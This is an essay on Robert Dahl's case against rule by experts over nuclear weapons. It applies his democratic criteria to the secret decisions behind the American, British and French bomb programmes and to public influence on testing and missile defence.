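# Guardianship and democratic control: nuclear weapons and advanced AI

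## Guardianship, democracy and the control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons can destroy a country within minutes, and it takes very few people to fire them. According to *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, a small group of military, scientific and bureaucratic experts makes day-to-day nuclear policy in every nuclear-armed state, while parliaments, courts and citizens have little part in it. In a democracy, one would expect citizens, directly or through people they elect, to have the authority to decide whether to build such weapons, where to aim them and when to use them.

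People who defend this arrangement usually reply that the subject is too complicated, and mistakes too dangerous, to leave decisions to the general public. The American political scientist Robert Dahl called the principle behind this reply guardianship. People now also ask who should decide about advanced artificial intelligence, but the argument over nuclear weapons is much older, and the most useful concepts come from it.

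Dahl (1915–2014) taught at Yale from 1946 until 1986 and was one of the leading theorists of democracy of his time. He made his name partly by arguing against the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who believed that a single "power elite" ran the United States. Dahl's study of the city of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), found several elites that had to compete and compromise with one another. He was not inclined to see a ruling clique everywhere, which makes it more striking that he saw something like one in nuclear policy. He raised the problem as early as 1953, in an essay on atomic energy excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), and returned to it in a short book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). In March 1985 he presented the book's case at the Catholic University of Chile, when the country was under military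 rule, and the lecture appeared in Spanish as *Las armas nucleares* (1985). Two chapters of *Democracy and its critics* (1989) deal with guardianship in general.

(The phrase "nuclear guardianship" also has an unrelated meaning: the writer Joanna Macy used it for Context Institute's subject in an interview, a project for the responsible care of radioactive waste.)

### What guardianship means

Guardianship is rule by a minority that the public cannot remove and that its supporters consider specially qualified by knowledge and virtue. The name comes from Plato, whose *Republic* describes a city ruled by philosopher-kings. Dahl finds a similar view in Confucius, about a century before Plato, and again in Lenin's doctrine of the vanguard party, which claimed power on the grounds that it understood the laws of history. The modern candidates are the scientists, officers and other specialists who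 manage nuclear forces. The knowledge said to qualify the rulers varies widely, from an understanding of justice in Plato to an understanding of history in Lenin and of weapons in the nuclear case.

Dahl (1998) explains in *On Democracy* that an advocate of guardianship can accept that everyone's good counts equally, and can promise a government that gives equal weight to everyone's interests. The advocate claims only that most people are not competent to bring this about. Supporters point out that patients rely on physicians, passengers rely on pilots, and parents decide for children who cannot yet judge their own interests. In *Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, a review of the 1985 book, Carmen Schaefer (1986) also used the comparison with children, writing that citizens who credit officials with superior moral judgment become "political children" under the care of parent-like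 decision-makers.

A true guardian would need three things.

- Moral knowledge is an understanding of which ends are worth pursuing and which risks it is right to impose on people.
- Instrumental knowledge is an understanding of how the world works and what a policy is likely to cause.
- Virtue, in Dahl's old-fashioned use of the word, is a steady will to seek the common good over one's own.

If a government is considering a proposal to aim a missile at a railway yard in the middle of a city, an engineer may know how close to the yard the warhead will land, and a physicist may know how far the fires will spread. This is instrumental knowledge. Whether the military gain could justify killing the people who live nearby is a moral question that instrumental knowledge can't answer. Virtue also matters, because an official could understand both the technical and moral questions and still recommend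 the proposal to protect a budget or a career.

As Dahl states the case for guardianship, guardians need both knowledge and virtue, but only to a satisfactory degree, within human limits. Supporters do not have to defend the officials currently in charge, since they can argue that a society could find and train better ones. Dahl thought nuclear weapons probably provided the strongest argument for guardianship, because few policies are so complex and none could harm so many people. He still rejected it, mainly because he saw no reason to think weapons experts had better moral judgment than other people and did not trust anyone with power that the public could not take back.

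### What a democratic process requires

To say that nuclear policy escapes democratic control, one needs some idea of what control would look like. Dahl works this out by imagining an association whose members consider themselves equally qualified to take part in its decisions, provided they have the chance to learn about the issues. He asks what rules would keep them political equals, and arrives at four criteria:

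- Effective participation: before the association adopts a policy, all members have an equal and effective opportunity to make their views known to the others.
- Voting equality: when the time comes to decide, every member has an equal and effective opportunity to vote, and all votes count equally.
- Enlightened understanding: within reasonable limits of time, every member has an equal and effective opportunity to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences.
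- Control of the agenda: the members alone decide how matters come up for decision and, if they choose, which ones.

He adds a fifth, inclusion, which requires that all or nearly all adult permanent residents have these rights. Without it, a small ruling class could meet the other four among its own members.

The fourth criterion is less obviously necessary than the others. Dahl explains it with a story about wealthy members who dislike equality. They propose a constitution with free discussion, equal votes and good information, but the assembly may consider only proposals from an executive committee, and only the largest property holders may join that committee. The other members would have equal votes but could never vote on anything that threatened the rich. An electorate could be in much the same position about nuclear weapons if it chose its leaders freely but never had the chance to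 consider how they planned to use the arsenal.

The third criterion is the hardest for nuclear policy to meet because much of the relevant information is secret and much of the rest is technical. A government could in principle publish more, but publication alone would not make a targeting plan understandable to someone who had only an evening to study it.

Dahl says that no state has ever fully met these criteria and that none is likely to, so he uses them to measure how close a government comes. Tax policy falls short of them too, so a critic of nuclear policy has to show that it falls much further short, or that citizens have no way of narrowing the gap. The criteria also concern only how people decide, so a public could meet every one of them and still choose a cruel or foolish nuclear strategy. Sterre van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), an article on whether nuclear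 weapons and democracy are compatible, takes the same procedural approach and deliberately sets aside whether the weapons are moral.

### Delegated and alienated authority

Dahl's criteria don't require citizens to make every decision themselves. Democracies routinely hand decisions to ministers, judges, central bankers and generals. The important distinction is between delegated authority, which the public lends to officials and can take back, and alienated authority, which the public has given up and has no regular way to recover.

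Dahl's example is a visit to the doctor. A good physician knows far more than the patient about the illness, its likely course and the available treatments, and a sensible patient will often follow the physician's recommendation. This is delegation, because the patient still decides whether to have the treatment and can ask for a second opinion or find another doctor. If the patient instead signed a paper giving the physician the final say over every future treatment, with no right to refuse or to leave, the physician's knowledge would be the same, but the patient would have alienated authority over their own body. Dahl adds that the comparison with government is imperfect, because a state can enforce its decisions on people who never agreed to them.

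Guardianship in the full sense requires the second arrangement, in which people could not take back their authority when they saw fit. Dahl says their only recourse would be revolution. He therefore thinks it is beside the point that elected officials sometimes abuse their powers too. Such abuse is a serious problem, but it is a problem of delegated authority.

Van Buuren, drawing on the political theorist Josiah Ober, gives a workable test for whether a country has delegation. Citizens must be able to remove their representatives, and they must have a choice between distinct candidates and enough information to judge between them. A country can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third.

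That case worried Dahl most. In a passage from the 1985 book, reproduced in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, he imagines citizens who know too little even to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate. They still vote and their constitution has not changed, but in practice they have lost control and live under what he calls a "de facto regime of guardianship". He thought Americans had done something like this with nuclear weapons when they "turned over to a small group of people decisions of incalculable importance".

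That judgment seems to conflict with Dahl's Chilean lecture, where he describes the American officials who decide about nuclear weapons as formally, and to some extent really, subject to political controls, and perhaps responsive to public opinion. On that description their authority is delegated, however badly the public supervises it. The best reading of Dahl seems to be that alienation comes in degrees, which would reconcile the two statements. A public may keep the legal right to take power back while gradually losing the understanding it would need to use that right well. On this reading, the presence of an election or an expert committee does not settle whether a public has delegated a decision or alienated it.

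As a remedy, Dahl (1987) proposed new institutions in *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia*, among them a "minipopulus" of randomly chosen citizens. These institutions would help citizens who have not mastered a complex issue to make an informed judgment either about the issue itself or about whom to trust with it and on what terms.

### Deterrence and the main nuclear decisions

"Nuclear policy" covers several different decisions, and the public has more control over some than others. Most of them depend on deterrence, or preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. States rely on deterrence because they have no dependable defence against nuclear missiles. In a private letter from 1956, which Dahl cites, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote that the use of arms lay more and more in deterring war and less and less in winning it.

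Deterrence aims to avoid a war that almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to fight, but it requires each side to convince the other that it would fight. Its supporters fully recognise how awkward this is. Van Buuren calls the strategy a form of collective bluff and points out that it draws democracies into relying on deception. A government that did not really intend to retaliate could hardly tell its own voters without also telling the enemy.

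A first strike is the use of nuclear weapons before the enemy has used them, and a second strike is their use in reply. A country might launch a first strike during a conventional war because it was losing. Van Buuren cites an American estimate from 1985 that the government would have two or three days to decide on a first strike after a Soviet attack on Europe. But a leader who wants to reply to enemy missiles before they land may have only minutes to decide after they are detected.

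The first decision is whether to build nuclear weapons or, for a country that has them, whether to keep them. It depends on whether deterrence prevents at least some attacks, and whether that benefit outweighs the dangers of having an arsenal, such as accidents and becoming a target. Van Buuren observes that any democracy with nuclear weapons has implicitly answered yes to both questions. There is usually time to debate this publicly, whether or not a government allows it.

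The next decision is what to build, including how many weapons, of what kinds, and whether to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile. Legislatures have some control over this because they approve the funding. In the twentieth century, the US Congress had a say in the nature of the arsenal, which affected how a president could use it.

Governments must also decide where to aim their nuclear weapons. Dahl lists the possible targets in what he considers increasing order of moral horror: military forces, command centres, industry and transport, and cities. But he warns against relying much on these distinctions. The most important Soviet command centre, for example, was Moscow. In war games that the German defence ministry ran in 1962, the players chose only military targets, and the simulated death toll was still between 10 and 15 million. Choosing targets therefore roughly determines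 how many civilians will die, even though it looks like a technical matter of matching warheads to targets. Voters rarely learn enough about these plans to object to them.

The public has the least say in the decision to launch. A single president or prime minister generally makes it, with checks by a handful of other officials at most. In France two military officials must verify that a launch order is carried out properly, and in Israel two people must authorise a launch, but according to van Buuren neither country gives the legislature or the courts a part in the decision. Legislators approve the defence budgets that maintain these arsenals every year, but van Buuren argues that approving the weapons' existence does not amount to consenting to any particular use of them.

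## How a few people came to decide nuclear policy

Dahl wrote that Americans had turned nuclear decisions over to a small group of people. Historians can now check much of this claim because governments have opened many of their early files. Records from the United States, Britain and France confirm that small groups made the decisions. They give less support to the idea that the public turned those decisions over, since in several cases the public did not know there was a decision to make.

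### The Manhattan Project

The American bomb programme began with private lobbying. In 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possible military uses of uranium, and Roosevelt set up a small exploratory committee. By 1942 this effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, under the US Army. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that the project's security team would have silenced anyone who publicly called for an American atomic bomb.

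Officials deliberately kept Congress out of the atomic bomb project. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran much of the country's wartime research, told Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Roosevelt paid for the early research out of special funds he could spend at his discretion. Bush guessed that the whole effort would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. Officials rebuffed members of Congress who asked where the money was going, including Harry Truman, then a senator. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to raise the matter on the House floor but backed down. Officials eventually told a few legislators about the project, but their job was to approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet.

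At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make. According to Wellerstein, fewer than a dozen had a say in wartime policy on the bomb. This mattered because the project's purpose changed. It began as a way to deter Germany, which American officials wrongly believed was committed to building a bomb. By 1945 the target had become Japan, and the people in charge mostly assumed that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any. A group of scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion about the change, but nobody in authority took their proposals seriously.

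Roosevelt can hardly be blamed for not holding a public debate about a secret weapon during a world war, but he is easier to fault for not having a wider circle, even a secret one, that could have questioned the change of purpose. The public learned about the project on 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Soviet spies had already penetrated it deeply, so Stalin probably knew more about it than most of Congress.

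### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, Congress had its first real chance to decide who should control the bomb. The officials who had run the wartime project proposed a bill to keep atomic energy under a largely military and insulated body, and Congress rejected it almost at once. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how scientists lobbied for civilian control, with some success. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. It also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress, to supervise the commission.

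The same Act made much of the wartime secrecy permanent. Information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it. Under the Act, whole categories of information about nuclear weapons were "born secret", meaning they were classified from the moment anyone produced them until a reviewer released them. According to van Buuren, this applied even to information that someone had put together from unclassified sources, so it was impossible to know exactly what the rule covered.

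Officials also used the rule for purposes that had little to do with protecting designs. When congressional investigators accused members of the atomic scientists' federation of communist sympathies, the government often refused to show the scientists' lawyers the relevant information, citing national security.

Congress had therefore openly debated and passed a law that made later open debate much harder. Formally, elected representatives had delegated authority to a commission they had created, on terms they could change. In 1954 they changed some of those terms so that private companies could develop nuclear power. But citizens who wanted to know how the commission used its authority had to rely mainly on the 18 members of the Joint Committee, who did much of their work in private.

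### The hydrogen bomb

The first big test of these arrangements came in the autumn of 1949. The Soviet Union had detonated an atomic bomb on 29 August, and Truman, now president, announced the news on 23 September. The US government then had to decide whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a panel of leading scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer. In a secret report of 30 October 1949, the panel advised against the effort to develop a hydrogen bomb, and most of its members warned that such a bomb "might become a weapon of genocide". The commissioners split three to two against it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the physicist Edward Teller and several of his colleagues, and Senator Brien McMahon supported it. McMahon, who chaired the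 Joint Committee, lobbied Truman hard. Truman referred the question to the secretaries of state and defence and the chairman of the commission.

The secret leaked in November, when another member of the Joint Committee, Senator Edwin Johnson, mentioned the superbomb on television. Even so, there was little informed public argument before Truman decided. The British Academy's *Chronology* of nuclear decisions records that he made the decision on 31 January 1950 and announced it the same day. The government did not publish much of the argument behind the decision until 1954, when it released the transcript of Oppenheimer's security hearing.

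This episode only partly fits the picture of rule by experts. A small circle made the decision in secret, but an elected president overruled the scientific advisers, with strong encouragement from elected members of Congress. The public had no chance to hear the advisers' case while it could still affect the decision. Secrecy was also poorly suited to this decision, since nobody needed a bomb design to understand the main question, which was whether to build a weapon whose only obvious targets were very large cities.

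Dahl's 1953 essay on atomic energy came out less than four years later. In the excerpts that Arms Control Wonk reproduces, he treats it as fact that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy. Secrecy had put decisions affecting an enormous number of people under the control of very few. Even without secrecy, he thought, the choices themselves might be too difficult for most people to understand. He accepted that a fairly small number of people determine most policies in any real democracy, but thought atomic energy an unusually extreme case. He also allowed that it might be "no more than a passing adjustment" by a healthy democracy to a new situation.

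### The British decision

The 1946 Act barred the United States from sharing nuclear information even with close allies, which ended British hopes of continuing the wartime partnership. By then British prime ministers were used to treating the bomb as a private matter. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, an introduction to a collection of cabinet papers, describes how Winston Churchill's minister for the bomb, Sir John Anderson, suggested in March 1944 telling the ministers in charge of the armed services about the project, and Churchill replied "I do not agree."

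On 1 July 1945, four days before a general election, Churchill initialled Britain's consent to the use of the bomb against Japan. Clement Attlee, who soon replaced him as prime minister, later recalled that he had not known the bomb was nearly ready. In early 1945, the king's private secretary knew more about it than anyone in the War Cabinet except Churchill and Anderson. As late as April 1954, an MP asked Churchill in Parliament whether he had been unable to trust even the War Cabinet with his wartime nuclear agreement with Roosevelt (Hansard, 1954).

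Attlee involved slightly more people in nuclear decisions. In August 1945 he set up a committee of ministers, GEN 75, to deal with atomic energy. When MPs pressed him about the bomb that month, he said he had to discuss it with Britain's allies and would "prefer not to make any statement" (Hansard 1945). In October 1946 two of his economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, argued in GEN 75 that the country could not afford a uranium plant costing £30–40 million over five years. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted on having a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it" and won the argument.

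The formal decision came on 8 January 1947 from a different committee, GEN 163, which Attlee called together for that one meeting. It consisted of Attlee and five other ministers, but not Dalton or Cripps. *What's the Context?* (2022), a post by the British government's own historians on the History of Government blog, says it was no coincidence that the spending ministers were absent. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, even William Penney, the physicist who would lead the work, did not hear of the decision until May.

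Parliament first heard of the programme on 12 May 1948, sixteen months after the decision to build the bomb. The defence minister, A. V. Alexander, included atomic weapons in a list of the types under development and said it would not be "in the public interest" to add anything. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was amazed to discover that Attlee's government had also concealed a budget of about £100 million from Parliament.

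Attlee's defenders can reasonably argue that the country would have agreed with him. In November 1945 Churchill, then leading the opposition, told the Commons that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and no one challenged him. The History of Government blog adds that the government saw the Soviet Union as a threat and had no alliance to protect Britain, since NATO was still more than two years away. But if most MPs would have said yes, it is less clear why Attlee could not ask them. Everyone involved knew that a British weapon was about five years off, so this was not an emergency that left him only minutes to act.

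Later British governments made these decisions in different ways. In June 1954 a committee under Churchill authorised a hydrogen bomb programme. When the full cabinet heard about it on 7 July, the meeting broke up in disarray, partly because some ministers complained that nobody had consulted them. The cabinet agreed on 26 July after further discussion. The government announced the plan in February 1955, so voters knew about it before the general election three months later.

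In October 1973 Prime Minister Edward Heath and three ministers approved the development of a major upgrade, later called Chevaline, to help Britain's Polaris missiles get past Moscow's defences. Labour won the election of October 1974 on a manifesto that renounced any move to "a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons". The following month its leader, Harold Wilson, told his cabinet that the improvements were relatively cheap and did not involve a new generation of missiles. By 1977 the estimated cost had reached £810 million. Parliament learned of the project only in January 1980, after two more changes of prime minister.

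### The French programme

In France the secrecy outlasted several governments. The historical chronology of the French atomic energy commission, CEA (2025), lists a few people behind the early programme. Pierre Guillaumat took over the commission's administration in 1951, and the politician Félix Gaillard presented its first five-year plan in 1952. The National Assembly approved the plan, which funded reactors that could produce plutonium, and rejected a Communist amendment that would have ruled out military use. The deputies thus knowingly kept a bomb possible without voting to build one.

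In 1954 the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, took the first step towards the decision by creating a Bureau d'Études Générales ("office of general studies"), a name that did not reveal its purpose. Colonel Albert Buchalet became its director the next year, and the armed forces and the commission signed agreements on the work in 1955 and 1956. Five more prime ministers held office before Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, and voters elected a new Assembly in January 1956, but the programme continued in secret throughout. Many leading politicians doubted that the country could afford it while fighting colonial wars, so secrecy also let its supporters avoid a debate they might have lost.

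De Gaulle made the programme public and, as the historian Renaud Meltz (2022) explains, based French strategy and foreign policy on an independent nuclear force. France tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of that year, his government pushed the funding law for the force through the Assembly by making it a question of confidence. Deputies could then stop the law only by bringing down the government, which they tried and failed to do.

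In *Nuclear deterrance and forbidden democracy in France*, the sociologist Andrée Michel (1991) argues that Parliament was neither informed of nor involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. Her claim is too broad, given the votes of 1952 and 1960, but it fits the years in between, when officials and a few ministers made the most important decisions.

Van Buuren draws on the political scientist Thomas Fraise's comparison of this secrecy in Britain, France and Sweden, the last of which considered building a bomb but never did. All three governments hid from voters the costs, risks and achievements of their programmes, and whether they were pursuing a weapon. Fraise traces the secrecy partly to real security concerns, but also to American diplomatic pressure and domestic political choices. This matters for Dahl's argument because a government could have made those political choices differently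 without revealing how to build a bomb.

In *How to hide a cloud?*, which covers the French test sites from 1957 to 1974, Fraise distinguishes "strategic secrets" about the arsenal from "dark secrets", the measurements of radioactivity. The authorities could not really keep the strategic secrets, because other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere. They had more success with the dark secrets, and hid the extent of the contamination. Foreign governments could thus learn a good deal about the bombs, while people living near the tests in Polynesia did not learn what had fallen on them. France has since become more open about the size of its arsenal, and according to The Loop, it and the United States are the only nuclear states that publish the number of their warheads.

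### How long the files stayed closed

Officials' papers on nuclear policy usually stay secret until the careers of everyone involved are over, so voters can't judge those officials even a few years late. Van Buuren cites a finding by the historian Matthew Connelly that US nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to be declassified. At that rate, a paper from the week of Truman's hydrogen bomb decision would have come out in 2007, when a voter who was 30 at the time of the decision would have been 87.

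The true figure may well be higher. According to The Cipher Brief's *Book Review* of Connelly's work, his team used only declassified records, and no one can calculate the final delay for a document that is still secret. But an average can hide a lot of variation, and the most important papers do not necessarily take the longest.

The "born secret" rule still makes nuclear information hard to release. The Federation of American Scientists points out that even a fixed age limit on government secrets would not free information classified under the Atomic Energy Act, which officials cannot declassify simply by ordering it. Even so, in the mid-1990s Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary led an initiative that released about 10 million pages on nuclear weapons. The Cipher Brief's *What Mar-a-Lago Is Teaching Us About the Declassification Process* reports a later official estimate that reviewers still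 had 40 to 80 million pages of unprocessed records to search.

The secrecy covered more than technical designs. Van Buuren notes that even in the United States, the most transparent of the nuclear states, officials denied accidents, distorted their histories and greatly understated the arsenal's cost. Citizens could have judged such information without training in physics.

### Where Congress and the public had influence

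There is also considerable evidence against the idea that a closed circle decided nuclear policy. Congress had put civilians in charge of atomic energy against the wishes of the wartime officials, and it voted on the money for nuclear forces every year. The Joint Committee had a legal right to be kept informed, and its members were active.

These powers were real but gave only coarse control. Civilian control moved authority from generals to presidential appointees, not to the public. The Joint Committee was one of the strongest supporters of a larger arsenal. Its members were entitled to that view, but others in Congress had little independent information with which to oppose them. The US stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Congress funded this growth, but voters could not look up the totals until the 1990s. Kennette Benedict, a former publisher of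 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that secrecy weakened congressional oversight as well as public control.

The campaign against nuclear testing is better evidence of public power. In the 1950s researchers found strontium-90, a radioactive substance from the tests, in babies' teeth and mothers' milk. Citizens organised, and Women Strike for Peace, a network founded in 1961, drew in some 50,000 women. Benedict credits them and other campaigners with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That is probably too much credit, since President John F. Kennedy also wanted to improve relations with Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis, and the treaty let both sides continue testing underground. Still, it is hard to imagine the treaty without public anger over fallout.

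The public also played a large part in the debate over missile defence. In 1967 the US government announced a system of nuclear-armed interceptors, with some sites near large cities. The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat it, and residents near Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to having the missiles nearby. President Richard Nixon redesigned the system in 1969 and moved most of it away from the cities. That August the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop the project, and it went ahead. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences.

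In both cases the public could learn the important facts without a security clearance. Researchers could measure fallout in baby teeth, and homeowners could see where the army wanted to put missiles. Scientists outside the government could then argue with officials on fairly equal terms, and politicians had to answer them. This suggests that secrecy did more than complexity to keep people out, at least on these questions, since missile defence was among the most technical parts of nuclear policy. Many people also took part in the campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s. Targeting plans and the president's authority to launch stayed largely out of the public's reach.

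The political scientist Aaron Friedberg makes a broader case for public influence. In 1941 Harold Lasswell warned of a "garrison state", a society dominated by specialists in violence. Friedberg asked in 1992 why the United States had not become one, despite decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union. He argued that Americans distrusted central power and could act on that distrust through Congress and elections. Their resistance limited how far politicians could raise taxes, draft young men and direct industry.

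Friedberg shows that a small elite did not control American defence policy as a whole, but his argument is a weaker reply to Dahl about nuclear weapons. The public limited what the state could take from it, mainly money and soldiers, and nuclear weapons needed less of both than a large conventional army. President Dwight Eisenhower relied on them in the 1950s partly for that reason. Van Buuren cites Friedberg for the view that the weapons spared democracies the pressure of constant conventional war. Resistance to a garrison state may therefore have helped push the country towards the weapons the public controlled least.

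### Whether the public gave this power away

People can delegate or alienate only an authority that they have had some chance to exercise, so neither word fits the first decisions to build a bomb very well. American voters did not lend Roosevelt the power to start the Manhattan Project, and French voters did not surrender the question of a bomb to Colonel Buchalet's office, because nobody had offered either group the decision.

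Roosevelt and Attlee were elected leaders with general responsibility for defence. British voters could therefore be said to have delegated nuclear policy in 1945 along with everything else, and Parliament could have removed Attlee whenever it liked. But Parliament could hardly remove him over a decision it had not heard about, and delegation in van Buuren's sense requires that citizens have enough information to judge the people they elect. MPs would probably have approved, which is a point in favour of Attlee's policy, but that does not turn their silence into permission.

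After 1946 the American case looks more like delegation. Congress set the terms, voted the money and kept the power to reverse its decisions, and in the 1970s it abolished both the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee. The public also kept its formal rights over the size of the arsenal and the plans for using it, but for decades it lacked the information to exercise those rights. Dahl's charge of alienation is fair here if it means a loss of practical control that a more open government could partly reverse.

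The people who held this power also differed somewhat from the guardians in Dahl's theory. Truman overruled his scientific advisers, and Attlee's ministers decided to build a bomb months before they told the physicist who would have to build it. Unelected officials had more freedom to act in France, where governments rarely lasted long. In all three countries, though, the small group usually included elected politicians, and much of its power came from controlling what other elected politicians knew. That control over information is easier to change than a gap in expertise. In March 2007, sixty years after the only meeting of GEN 163, Tony Blair's government put the renewal of Britain's nuclear force to a vote in Parliament and won.

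## Dahl's argument against nuclear guardians

Dahl's 1985 argument is mostly a reply to people who would openly defend leaving nuclear decisions to experts, on the grounds that experts would decide better. Secrecy explains much of how small groups came to control nuclear policy, but a government could publish nearly everything and still leave the decisions to experts for this reason.

### The case for guardians

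The case for guardians starts from the harm a mistake could do. Nobody can undo a nuclear war the way a legislature can repeal a bad tax law, so the people who decide should be as competent as possible. Few voters have time to learn how warning systems work or how an adversary might interpret a new missile. Voters would also need knowledge to supervise any experts they hired.

In *On Democracy*, Dahl imagines a would-be guardian who promises to weigh everyone's interests equally. The guardian can also point out that adults often misjudge what is good for them, as most people admit when they look back on their own decisions. Dahl accepts that corrupt and brutal governments have often used guardianship as an excuse, but he says this abuse does not refute the idea, and that democratic ideas would also look poor under the same harsh test.

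His own argument appears in the Chilean lecture, which he adapted from the book. He does not number his premises, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Decisions about nuclear weapons require moral judgment as well as technical knowledge.
2. The people who make nuclear policy have no better moral judgment than other citizens, and nobody has a reliable way to find people who do.
3. Their technical knowledge is narrow, and it rests partly on assumptions that are not technical.
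4. When a choice depends on risk, uncertainty and trade-offs between values, there is no expert answer.
5. Power that the public cannot take back tends to corrupt the people who hold it, however wise and honest they are at first.
6. Guardianship at its worst is worse than democracy at its worst, and even at its best it denies most people a basic freedom and the chance to develop morally.

Dahl concludes that a prudent person should reject guardianship even for nuclear weapons. A true guardian needs moral knowledge, instrumental knowledge and virtue, so Dahl only has to show that one of them is missing. In *On Democracy*, he concludes that no adults are so definitely better qualified than others that they should have complete and final authority over the government. Because this claim is comparative, he doesn't have to show that experts are bad at their jobs.

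### Moral knowledge

Dahl used *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter the American Catholic bishops issued in 1983, to show how much of nuclear policy is moral. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter criticised the letter severely, but Dahl said that even its harshest critics did not deny that nuclear decisions call for moral judgment. Dahl took five questions from the letter and the debate around it.

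Dahl begins by asking whether nuclear war is ever morally justifiable. In his 1956 letter, Eisenhower expected that war would eventually mean both destroying the enemy and committing suicide, so it would no longer matter exactly who had more weapons. The bishops could not imagine any situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, even a limited one.

It is harder to decide whether deterrence is permissible, because deterrence means risking a war that one believes it would be wrong to fight. Some opponents held that no risk of such a terrible war was acceptable, and that the United States should scrap its weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Supporters answered that scrapping them would make war more likely, and that some risk was better than surrendering to Soviet domination. A reasonable choice between these positions depends on how likely and how bad each outcome would be,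 and on whether one cares more about getting the best outcome or avoiding the worst. Dahl thought experts had to rely on impressions and moral intuitions, because they could specify almost none of the quantities involved.

This dilemma persisted after the Cold War. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) returned to his 1986 book and found that the basic paradox was the same. Nuclear weapons deter only if there is some prospect of using them, but weapons that are easy to use could lead to highly immoral consequences.

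Dahl then asks when a country might use the weapons. In the Catholic doctrine of just war, a war must have some probability of success, its harm must be in proportion to the good it can achieve, and soldiers must not directly attack civilians. If any use of nuclear weapons would probably lead to all-out war, it seems to follow that no country should use them first. The moral conclusion depends on an estimate of how wars escalate. Dahl also asks whether the United States should fire back if the Soviet Union launched its missiles. The gut reaction is yes, but a thoughtful person would ask what purpose firing back would serve. The bishops condemned retaliation against enemy cities even after the enemy had struck American ones.

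His ranking of targets by moral horror has a similar problem. The US Defense Department's list contained some 40,000 military and paramilitary targets, including 60 in Moscow alone, so even a strictly "military" attack would have killed enormous numbers of civilians. Dahl says that every civilised moral system condemns the mass killing of innocent people, but adds that even this principle becomes complicated when every available choice will kill some of them. Officials have also made moral arguments about targeting, as Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did in 1962 when he argued that it was morally better to aim at military forces. An essay in VQR, a literary quarterly, suggests that strategists are eager to use such arguments when the strictly military case is not convincing enough.

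The remaining question is when it would be right to yield, which Dahl thought fear and taboo had made almost impossible to discuss. A social scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, had tried to study how wars end and found that the subject was unwelcome. Dahl relied here on Paul Bracken's 1983 book about the command of nuclear forces. Bracken knew of no study of how to end a war in Europe, and he doubted that leaders could keep control of their forces once one had started. A submarine crew who heard that their home port and their families were gone could hardly be expected to hold back. If that is right, leaders might never get the chance to yield, so they would have to face the moral question before the war began.

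Dahl saw no reason to think the small circle who set American nuclear policy were especially good at answering these questions. Their expertise was in something else, and he suspected it might even dull their moral sense. Some might avoid the questions because they found them so disturbing. Bracken thought much strategic debate was a ritual for convincing opponents that the country was serious, and sometimes a psychological defence against what was basically madness.

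The charge that people in the field avoid moral questions is hard to sustain now. A research centre at Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, has published *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (Roberts, May and colleagues, 2023), a collection of essays in which practitioners discuss whether deterrence is compatible with morality and how policymakers should deal with moral complexity, among other subjects. But Dahl's main point was that practitioners have no special ability to get the answers right, and writing about the subject does not show that they do.

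Ethics may have its own experts, which is more troubling for Dahl. A theologian who has studied proportionality for thirty years has probably noticed difficulties that most voters haven't, and the bishops' letter is a good example of what such people can contribute. In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko (2024) criticises Dahl's case on the grounds that governing requires virtues and skills that some people inevitably develop further than others.

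Dahl can accept this. Experts in ethics disagree about deterrence as sharply as anyone else, and outsiders have no agreed way to tell which of them are right. Nobody can test their moral judgments the way engineers test a missile's accuracy. The bishops also had their effect by persuading people, which required no power to command them. Specialists may be less necessary here than one would expect. *The Gordian Knot* (2013) argues that ordinary morality is good enough for judging nuclear weapons, but it does so partly by claiming that people have greatly exaggerated the weapons' power, which Dahl would hardly have accepted.

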